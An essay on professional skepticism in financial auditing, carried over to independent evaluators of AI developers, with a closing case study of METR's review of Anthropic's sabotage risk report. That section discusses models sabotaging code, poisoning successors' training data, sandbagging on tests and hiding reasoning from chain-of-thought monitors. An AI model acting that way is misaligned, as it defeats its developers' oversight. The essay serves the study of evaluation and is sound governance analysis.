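# Professional skepticism as a norm for independent evaluators of AI developers

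## What auditing standards require

Auditing standards require the accountants who check a company's financial statements to exercise professional skepticism. This means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs that something is wrong, and testing what the company's management tells them. Auditors must keep looking until their evidence reaches a certain quality, but they don't have to distrust anyone. The duty is binding in financial auditing, and some writers on AI governance now want outside evaluators of AI developers to work in the same spirit.

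### What an audit is for

Each year a company's management prepares financial statements: a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and explanatory notes. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence decisions people make based on the statements.

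The people who rely on an audit are mostly outsiders to the company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States. Its general standard for audits, *AS 1000* (2024), lists existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors among the users of financial statements. As the accounting firm SVA notes in *Auditors' Watchdog Role Requires Professional Skepticism*, the company pays for the audit, even though the auditor works for the public and for the audit committee of the company's board. The company still pays, but the PCAOB has replaced the term "audit client" with "company under audit". The release that accompanied AS 1000, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), explains that the PCAOB made the change after one commenter objected that "client" puts the auditor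 in a subservient position.

The people who know most about the accounts are also the people who prepared them. Anything management tells the auditor, orally or in writing, is a management representation. Such statements have some value, since a finance director usually knows where the money is. But a finance director who was right, honestly mistaken or lying would give the same answer, so the answer does little to show which is the case. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the international standard on fraud, states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else.

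### The definition and the duty

Many countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes. Paragraph 13(l) of IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200) defines professional skepticism as "an attitude that includes a questioning mind", alertness to signs of misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and "a critical assessment of audit evidence". Paragraph 15 requires the auditor to plan and perform the audit with this attitude, recognising that the financial statements may be materially wrong. The wording has been stable, and the Irish regulator's newest version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), has the same definition word for word.

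An attitude is hard to inspect, so the guidance attached to paragraph 15 lists what a skeptical auditor watches for: evidence that contradicts other evidence, information that casts doubt on a document or an answer, conditions that suggest fraud, and circumstances that call for extra work. It also gives an example in which fraud risk factors exist and the only support for a material figure is one document of a kind that is easy to fake. An auditor who accepts that document without further work has fallen short, even if they felt suspicious.

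Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that no material misstatement remains. This requires sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning enough evidence that is also relevant and reliable. The older American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1015*, explains why auditors cannot be certain. They test samples, and many of the figures they check are estimates that depend on future events. People who commit fraud conceal it, and if they collude, an auditor who has done everything properly may still find false evidence persuasive. Auditors also rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so.

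### The American wording, old and new

AS 1000 replaced AS 1015 and three other standards for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Both AS 1000 and AS 1015 describe skepticism as an attitude that combines a questioning mind with critical assessment of audit evidence. AS 1000 extends this assessment to other information that auditors obtain to comply with PCAOB rules. The PCAOB gives the example of Form AP, on which an audit firm reports the other firms that took part in an audit. If one of those firms reports hours that do not fit its work on the audit, a skeptical auditor notices and corrects the form.

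That is a small change. The more useful one is that paragraph .11 of AS 1000 breaks the exercise of skepticism into five elements:

1. Evaluating evidence objectively. This covers evidence that supports management's assertions as well as evidence that contradicts them, and the auditor asks whether there is enough of it and whether it is relevant and reliable. One commenter wanted a duty to search for contradictory evidence. The PCAOB did not add one, though it does expect skepticism to push auditors towards evidence that they obtain directly or from independent, knowledgeable sources.
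2. Remaining alert to conditions that may indicate misstatement, whether from error or fraud. An example is information that undermines an answer the auditor was planning to use as evidence.
3. Not being satisfied with evidence that is less than persuasive. Under AS 1015 the auditor could not settle for weak evidence because of a belief that management was honest. AS 1000 drops the "because", so weak evidence falls short whatever the auditor's reason for accepting it. The PCAOB first proposed that auditors not "rely" on such evidence at all, then retreated when a commenter pointed out that weak evidence can still count in combination with stronger evidence.
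4. Not assuming that management is honest or dishonest. The AS 1015 version ruled out assuming dishonesty and also ruled out assuming "unquestioned honesty", which arguably left auditors free to presume honesty so long as they kept asking questions. The new wording closes that gap.
5. Considering potential bias, both management's and the auditor's own. The skepticism paragraphs of AS 1015 had nothing on bias. The PCAOB's concern is that auditors want to avoid conflict with management, deliver a clean opinion before the filing deadline, keep the company satisfied, hold down costs and sell other services, and that any of these can tilt a judgment without the auditor noticing. Several commenters objected to the reference to the auditor's own bias, and the board kept it. It did not write in what one investor group wanted, an explicit duty to consider the bias that comes from the auditor's financial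 relationship with management.

Auditors do not always meet this requirement. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC reported shortcomings in auditors' work on fraud.

### Neutral stance or presumptive doubt

The fourth element is a neutral stance, researchers' term for assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. The main alternative is presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes that a claim may be wrong or biased until evidence supports it.

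In 2000 the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which worked under an earlier American oversight body, recommended a kind of forensic fieldwork in which auditors would presume the possibility of dishonesty at various levels of management, including collusion and falsified documents. An investor group raised the idea again in its comments on AS 1000. The PCAOB declined, on the ground that a presumption of dishonesty would have implications beyond the exercise of skepticism under the standard. This is a weak reason, because the panel had asked auditors to presume only that dishonesty was possible, not that it had occurred. Under an older version of the PCAOB's own fraud standard, auditors similarly had to keep in mind that material fraud could be present, regardless of their past experience with the company and their beliefs about management's honesty.

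The standards therefore require auditors to be neutral about people's honesty, but not to accept a claim until the evidence for it is persuasive. Presumptive doubt would also require persuasive evidence, and differs most clearly in how it treats documents. An auditor who started from doubt would check whether a contract was forged before anything looked wrong. Under ISA 200, the auditor may accept records as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise, and must investigate only once a doubt arises. ISA 200 is also slightly softer than AS 1000 about people. Its guidance says auditors cannot be expected to disregard their past experience of management's honesty, but that believing management is honest does not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence.

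The IAASB has since revised its fraud standard to put slightly less emphasis on trust. ISA 240 (Revised) applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and the IAASB staff publication *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains two deletions. The board deleted a phrase that required skepticism "notwithstanding" the auditor's past experience of management's honesty and integrity. It wanted auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes" and feared that any mention of past experience might work against that. The worry is odd because the phrase told auditors to set that experience aside, as some respondents to the board's consultation pointed out. The board also deleted a sentence that allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe the contrary. It thought this sentence merely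 repeated ISA 200 and undermined the duty stated directly after it, which was to investigate documents that look inauthentic.

The IAASB reports in its explanation of the revision that this second deletion split the 89 respondents. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that readers would take it as a new responsibility for authenticating evidence. Audit regulators wanted the board to go further and cut the same principle from ISA 200. But ISA 200 keeps the principle, and IAASA's 2026 text still has it, along with the passage on past experience. An auditor in 2027 may therefore still begin by taking an invoice as genuine. Some respondents also asked for a "suspicious mindset", a phrase that does not appear in the final requirements on skepticism. The revision does give auditors a new duty, when they respond to a fraud risk, to design procedures that neither favour evidence supporting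 management nor avoid evidence that might contradict it.

### From attitude to procedure

Near the end of an audit, management signs a letter confirming much of what it has told the auditor. The letter is necessary, but under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, it does not by itself provide sufficient appropriate evidence about the matters it covers. Under the American equivalent, AS 2805, it likewise does not replace the auditor's other procedures.

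How much other evidence the auditor needs depends on how likely a misstatement is. Auditors often express the relationship as a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that are materially wrong. IFAC's text of ISA 200 describes it as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, and adds that some auditors find a mathematical model useful for planning. The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the statements are materially wrong before the audit. It depends on how error-prone the figures are and how good the company's internal controls are, so the auditor can assess it but cannot lower it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement, and it is the only one of the two risks that the auditor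 controls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5% and puts the risk of material misstatement at 50%. The tolerable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%, so the procedures must catch nine in ten material misstatements. If two managers then give conflicting accounts of the same transaction and the auditor raises the risk of material misstatement to 100%, the tolerable detection risk falls to 5%, and the procedures must catch nineteen in twenty. Presumptive doubt, in these terms, means setting the risk of material misstatement close to 100% from the outset. ISA 200 treats risk assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement, but the general relationship holds that more doubt requires more or better evidence. Often the evidence has to be better, because adding more unreliable documents may not make up for their poor quality.

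A bank balance shows what "better" means. Say a company reports $40 million in an account at year end.

- The finance director tells the auditor that the money is there. This is a management representation, and it adds little to the figure in the accounts, which came from the same office.
- The auditor asks for the bank statement, and the company emails a copy. This is stronger if the bank really produced it. But the copy has passed through the company's hands, and the auditor has not yet heard anything from the bank.
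- The auditor writes to the bank directly, using contact details that the auditor has checked independently, and asks the bank to reply directly. Now the evidence comes from a knowledgeable outsider and management has had no chance to edit it.

If the bank reports $4 million, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate and a reason to reconsider everything else the finance director has said. If the bank reports $40 million, the auditor has persuasive evidence of the balance but not proof, because someone at the bank could be colluding with the company. The PCAOB's older standard includes such collusion among the ways a properly performed audit can miss a fraud.

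### When the company withholds evidence

Management might refuse to let the auditor write to the bank. Auditors call this a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps them from getting evidence they need to reach a conclusion. A refusal can have an innocent explanation, but in an appendix to the revised fraud standard, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants lists unwillingness to allow a confirmation request among the circumstances that may indicate fraud. The list also includes denied access to records, facilities or employees, unusual delays in providing information, and refusal to sign a written representation.

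Under ISA 200, an auditor may accept an audit only if management first acknowledges that it must provide all the relevant information it is aware of, any further information the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to the people from whom the auditor decides evidence is needed. Management that later withholds any of these breaks the terms of the engagement.

The auditor can look for another route to the same evidence. If none exists and the problem is contained, ISA 200 allows a qualified opinion, which accepts the statements except for a stated matter. If a qualified opinion would not be enough, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or, if the law permits, withdraw from the engagement. Note 24 of the PCAOB's AS 1000 likewise requires an auditor who cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence for a reasonable basis to disclaim or withdraw. A disclaimer formally states that the evidence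 does not allow an opinion. It does not accuse the company of anything, and the $40 million may well be in the account, but the auditor cannot sign on the finance director's word.

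## What research shows about auditors' skepticism

Researchers use questionnaires or observe how auditors handle a test case to find out whether they have the attitude that the standards require. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, argue that researchers have no agreed concept or measure of skepticism, and that their versions differ from those of regulators. Still, the experiments point to one recurring problem: auditors can notice a warning sign and hold back because acting on it would have drawbacks for them.

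### Measuring the attitude

Much of this research starts from a model that the accounting researcher Mark Nelson published in 2009. An auditor looks at evidence and forms a judgment, for example that the sales figure is riskier than it first appeared. The auditor then either acts on that judgment, by running more tests or telling a manager, or does nothing. In Nelson's model, the auditor's traits, knowledge and incentives affect both the judgment and the action, and the outcome adds to the experience the auditor brings to the next audit. So an audit can fail because nobody noticed a problem or because someone noticed it and didn't act. Better training might help auditors notice more problems, but it may not help when they already notice a problem and don't act on it.

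Nelson considered one auditor more skeptical than another if, given the same evidence, the first thought a misstatement was more likely. Nolder and Kadous note that researchers now commonly measure skepticism by how high auditors rate the risk of misstatement and how much extra evidence they want. These measures are convenient but crude, because an auditor who doubted every invoice would get the highest score whether or not anything was wrong.

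Kathy Hurtt's 2010 scale instead measures skepticism as a fairly stable part of someone's personality. People rate their agreement with 30 statements covering six traits. Three of the traits concern evidence: a questioning mind, a willingness to suspend judgment, and a search for knowledge. The fourth, interpersonal understanding, is a grasp of why people might mislead. The last two, autonomy and self-esteem, matter when the auditor has to reach an independent conclusion and defend it. Hurtt refined the statements on business students, then gave them to professional auditors to check that answers to related statements were consistent and that people who took the test twice got similar scores. These checks show that the scale measures something stable, but they don't show that high scorers do better audits.

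Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared two measures of skepticism among 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a Big Four accounting firm in the Netherlands. They used Hurtt's scale to represent the neutral stance. To represent presumptive doubt, they used the Rotter Interpersonal Trust Scale, a general questionnaire about trust in other people, and counted low trust as high doubt. Low trust predicted skeptical judgments and decisions better than Hurtt's scale did, particularly where the company's control environment made misstatement more likely.

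The three researchers see this as support for presumptive doubt, because auditing standards call for more skepticism where risk is higher. That conclusion goes too far. People who distrust others in general will probably distrust a finance director too, so the result is nearly circular. It doesn't show whether distrustful auditors would catch more misstatements, so it doesn't settle whether the PCAOB was wrong to keep the neutral stance.

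In an earlier dissertation, *A Study of Auditors’ Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments*, Quadackers (2009) found that higher-ranking auditors were more trusting, yet partners made the most skeptical judgments. Quadackers suggests that partners compensate for their trust. If that is right, something about experience or responsibility can outweigh disposition.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

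Suppose a junior auditor follows up a warning sign, runs over budget and irritates the company's finance staff, but the accounts turn out to be fine. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how supervisors rate such a person. According to a summary of the study for practitioners, the researchers kept the junior auditor's judgments and actions the same and looked at whether the result of the investigation changed the rating. Supervisors penalised appropriate skepticism when the auditor found no misstatement, which is known as the outcome effect.

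Maksymov, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) replicated the outcome effect in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation*. They suspected that budget overruns were part of the cause, but their attempt to reduce the effect failed. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the effect persists even when the supervisor approved the extra work.

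Auditors who follow up a warning sign usually find nothing wrong. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 accounts contain a material misstatement, and a certain warning sign appears in 80% of those and 10% of the sound accounts. Auditors will see the sign in 16 misstated accounts and 98 sound ones. They should follow it up every time, but about 86% of the follow-ups will find no misstatement. A supervisor who grades by results will mark auditors down for those follow-ups, even though they were right to investigate.

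An obvious remedy is to reward justified work that finds nothing. Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tested this in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an experiment with 112 audit seniors. The researchers told them all that they were new to the engagement and had already done some extra work that was justified but found nothing. Half then got a good evaluation for that work, and half got a middling one. Next, they all reviewed a sales figure whose growth fitted the industry data, although other measures, such as the number of customers, were falling. The fall ranged from minor to severe, and the auditors had to decide whether the account needed more investigation.

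The reward backfired because auditors saw it as a better result than they had expected and didn't think it would happen again, which made them less inclined to take another risk. They also failed to become more skeptical as the warning sign grew more severe. They recognised that a steep fall in customers did not fit the company's sales, but didn't act on it and were less willing to tell their manager, so a test of their judgment alone would have missed the problem. The published version of the study uses three experiments to show that such rewards can backfire, according to the abstract that Shipman (2021) reprints in *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors*.

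### Bias towards whoever hires the auditor

The auditors in the rewards experiment could see what they were ignoring, but most professionals don't notice the pressure that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, which makes it harder to resist. In this process, which they call moral seduction, reasons to please the company build up gradually and the auditor's conclusions shift with them, while the auditor sincerely believes that each conclusion is justified. If so, auditors' assurances that they are independent deserve little weight without other evidence.

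Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favour a company that hires them. The participants were 139 auditors at a Big Four firm in the United States. Each read five hypothetical cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as when to record revenue. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases on average, against 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). They also valued the disputed items more favourably to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

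The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it came only from a line telling participants who had hired them. They had no real client and no fee to lose. They also had reasons to be careful, since they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, some of the gap may not be bias, because someone advising an investor might reasonably think the job calls for a stricter standard.

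Two follow-up experiments with non-auditors tested whether the bias was conscious. In one, 112 people took part in groups of four, each as the buyer or seller of a company or as an agent for one side. The agents publicly valued the company, then gave the experimenters a private estimate. They earned an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million, so anyone who knew their public figure was slanted had a reason to correct it in private. In both experiments the private judgments stayed biased, so the participants had apparently come to believe them. Auditors are not supposed to be advocates, so the comparison is imperfect. But if auditors are similarly unaware of their own bias, the duty in AS 1000 to consider it may achieve little.

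### Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed auditors' circumstances rather than trying to change how they thought. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), which was less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

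The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
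- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers ran back-checks at plants under the old system and found that false reporting was routine. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in audits than in back-checks at the same plants.

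The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. The change does not seem to be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied. Plants also reduced their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations.

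The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it cannot show which part caused the effect. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also did not measure the auditors' attitudes, so the auditors may have stopped writing down false numbers without becoming more skeptical. It also helped that someone could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. Much of what accountants and evaluators of AI developers judge is harder to check.

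### What inspections can and cannot measure

PCAOB inspections are the closest thing to a back-check on audits of American public companies. The PCAOB found that the firm had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion in about 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier. SEC staff wrote in 2022 that inspections consistently find problems with skepticism about fraud, including auditors who responded to a fraud risk only by asking questions when they should also have tested the underlying transactions.

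These rates measure skepticism only indirectly. The PCAOB selects many audits because they look risky, so the share with deficiencies is probably higher than it would be in a random sample. An audit can also lack enough evidence because the auditor didn't know a rule or the firm was short of staff. And inspectors depend heavily on the audit file, so a skeptical auditor who keeps poor notes may do worse than a less skeptical one who documents everything. The fall from 46% to 39% may mean that auditors became more skeptical or that they got better at documenting their work.

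Quadackers cites a count by Beasley and colleagues of audit failings in SEC fraud cases. Auditors lacked skepticism in 60% of the cases and gathered too little evidence in 80%. But the SEC brings such cases after it has reason to think the accounts were false. Investigators who know this may judge the auditor's attitude more harshly, much as supervisors do when they know how an investigation turned out.

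### The cost of too much skepticism

Audit firms can reasonably object that more skepticism would waste effort. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite a study of 160 sampling tests across 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement and 90% found either none or one of no more than 0.5% of the recorded balance. Of the auditors in their own experiment, 26% had never detected a material misstatement. An auditor who treated every account as probably fraudulent would spend most of the budget checking accounts that had little or nothing wrong with them.

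Still, the rewards experiment suggests that auditors also put too little effort into investigating severe warning signs. Getting them to respond when the evidence gets worse would make more sense than telling them to be more suspicious of everything, which would be inefficient.

There is less evidence on whether skepticism makes clients less cooperative. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer include strained client relations among the downsides of skepticism, but their experiment tests how auditors respond to incentives and does not measure lost cooperation. In Gujarat, stricter auditing did not noticeably reduce the share of plants that submitted their audits. In the second year, the share was 70% under the new system and 64% under the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit, which may have encouraged cooperation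 more than any goodwill towards the auditor. Honest auditing also cost about 21,000 rupees more per audit.

### Traits, training, supervision and pay

Some research supports hiring auditors for skeptical traits. IFAC's *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a review of studies from 2013 to 2015, concludes that a questioning mind and presumptive doubt predict skeptical judgments, and that auditors with more integrity and fortitude hold firmer in disagreements with management. It also finds that skepticism generally grows with experience. But a firm will probably lose much of the benefit of hiring skeptical auditors if it gives them worse evaluations when their skepticism uncovers no problem.

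Training may have the same flaw as supervision. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer point out that firms usually teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement, so trainees learn to expect that extra work will find something. They recommend adding cases in which the extra work is justified but finds nothing. This seems sensible, though they did not test it.

They also surveyed 127 audit supervisors. Those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a junior auditor's justified but fruitless work rated that auditor higher. So did those with more experience of workplaces where colleagues consulted one another. In the main experiment, auditors who had often received such rewards in the past were also more motivated to be skeptical, though a single reward still backfired. These are correlations, but they suggest that firms need to reward this work routinely, starting with senior staff.

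The strongest evidence supports changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, although it comes from pollution readings rather than company accounts. US reforms of company audits have been more cautious. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, but as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out, the Act's rotation rule requires only the lead audit partner, not the firm, to step aside after five years.

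## How the norm enters AI evaluation

Writers on AI auditing first drew on accounting for lessons about who should choose the auditor, who should pay, and who should check the work. They wrote less about the auditor's attitude, and when they did, they rarely used the accountants' term, "professional skepticism."

### Early borrowings from auditing

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes an internal audit that a company's own staff carry out while an AI system is still in development. The staff set the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system, reflect on the results and decide how to handle the risks. The framework borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Internal auditors can see unfinished models and training data that outsiders usually can't, but they work for the company they are judging. Skepticism is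 mostly implicit in the procedure, since auditors who collect documents and run tests depend less on what the development team tells them.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied outside auditors in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation (the field of the Gujarat experiment), and concluded that audits are unlikely to hold AI developers to account without carefully designed institutions around them. They focused more on the auditor's circumstances than on the auditor's attitude, which was probably the right place to start given what happened in Gujarat.

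*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed governance audits of the companies that build language models, model audits before release, and application audits of the products built on the models, with the findings of each informing the others. The proposal sets out what auditors should examine but leaves largely implicit how far they should believe what a company says.

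Later proposals built on all three papers but shifted the emphasis. By 2026 the leading proposal was to audit the whole company and leave firms that only build products on someone else's model to other kinds of review.

### The searching attitude

The closest early counterpart to professional skepticism is the "searching attitude" that *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists among six requirements for outside scrutiny of the most capable language models. The paper doesn't name professional skepticism, but it uses Enron's auditors as a warning and attributes their failure to formulaic auditing standards as well as a lack of independence.

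Anderljung and colleagues worry that evaluators will only run a fixed set of tests. Standard tests go out of date quickly as models improve, and developers can game them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only during testing. They therefore say evaluators should try to "break" a model by provoking unwanted behaviour, "stretch" it to find the upper limit of its abilities, and look for abilities nobody has thought to test for. They suggest that evaluators who do this may be more like scientists than auditors, because they are adding to knowledge of the system, whereas an auditor compares it with best practice.

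The contrast is a bit unfair to auditors, who are also supposed to go beyond a checklist. But professional skepticism mainly concerns evidence from people who may be mistaken or lying, while the searching attitude mainly concerns a system that its own developer may not understand. An evaluator needs both, because on this account outside scrutiny is meant to verify what developers say and find out what they don't know. The searching attitude also takes more effort in one respect, since it requires evaluators to look for problems, whereas the PCAOB declined to give auditors a duty to search for contradictory evidence.

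To encourage searching, the paper recommends legal protection for good-faith work, several independent teams competing to expose problems, and ideally pay that rewards the teams that succeed. Paying for success would create an outcome effect, because a team that searched well and found nothing would earn less than one that got lucky. Teams might also learn to look for flaws that are easy to show. Paying for justified searches instead could also backfire, as it did with auditors.

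Anderljung and colleagues also credit Raji's work with the argument that developers must give up some control over who the evaluators are, what they examine, what access they get and what happens to their results. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Anderljung, asked for "scientific objectivity" and for protection against retaliation when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions.

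### A worked example: METR and Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began checking the argument on 20 August and published its findings on 28 October in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

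METR was not bound by AS 1000, but its five elements of skepticism are a useful standard for judging what it did.

METR read the report with and without redactions, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and some unpublished test data. AS 1000 calls for an objective evaluation of evidence on both sides, and METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's case. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks partly because users could trick it past its safeguards. METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a model can be both gullible and capable. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

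METR also said where it thought Anthropic had overstated its evidence. In one set of trials, auditors identified models that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. METR pointed out that the bad behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, so the trials gave little assurance about subtler problems. Looking for such overstatements is close to what AS 1000 means by considering management's bias, although an overstatement can also be an honest mistake.

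METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions it expected to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had not seen the model deliberately perform badly on tests during training. A third was that Anthropic knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential to judging the model's most dangerous abilities.

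The answers are management representations. An auditor gets a letter of such representations near the end of an audit, but METR asked for the answers near the start of its work, when it could still follow up on them. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read them, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. Outsiders cannot do the same, because METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

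METR then asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for possible misrepresentation. This is a good example of the neutral stance, because METR looked for evidence that could have exposed a lie without accusing Anthropic of lying. Keeping the answers from the interviewees mattered because employees who had read them might have repeated the company's position.

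Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, who gave no substantially different account. This is thin evidence, because one employee may not know much about most of the ten assumptions, and someone who volunteers to speak to an evaluator may not be typical. Employees are also less independent than the bank that confirms a company's balance, since they work for the company whose answers they are checking.

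**Following up a reassuring answer.** The most revealing step concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Monitors can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but only if the model writes its intentions down. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it, and a monitor reading the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

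On the checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about its training methods, so the original answer seems to have been an honest error.

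METR had treated a reassuring answer as less than persuasive and asked for more, as AS 1000 requires. It also showed the alertness the standard requires by using the correction to challenge the rest of the argument. One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write down its reasoning about misaligned goals, especially after training pressure of this kind. It listed this as a significant issue that slightly lowered its confidence in the overall conclusion.

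The episode partly shows that the method works, since a written question and a follow-up exposed an error that Anthropic had missed in its own report. But Anthropic produced the correction from records that METR did not have. If Anthropic had looked less carefully and again answered "negligible", METR would have had little evidence to dispute the answer. The correction also gives some reason to doubt the answers that nobody followed up on.

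Of the elements of professional skepticism, METR did least to consider its own bias. It disclosed that a few of its staff had given Anthropic informal feedback on drafts before the official review began. In a financial audit, commenting on a document and then judging it would raise concern that the auditor was partly reviewing its own work. METR also depends on developers for access, and the review does not discuss whether that might affect METR's judgment. Research on auditors suggests that METR's staff could be biased in this way without noticing.

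### What METR could not check

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but part of its agreement depended on estimates it could not verify. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, citing estimates of effective compute, which express how much computation a model's performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute and got only a little more information at first, then a fuller explanation, but it still could not directly verify the estimates. The estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that METR considered relevant to its assessment of the report's claims.

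METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, under which Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not alter its conclusions or tone. METR understood that the purpose of this review was to catch confidential information, but the understanding was informal. The arrangement worked here, but METR's assessment was favourable, and it is harder to know how the arrangement would have worked with a damning one.

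When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. An auditor working under AS 1000 could not assume good faith.

### Grading what the auditor takes on trust

Three months later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much confidence it supports and how far it relies on the company's word. They counted METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level.

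| Level | Typical length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
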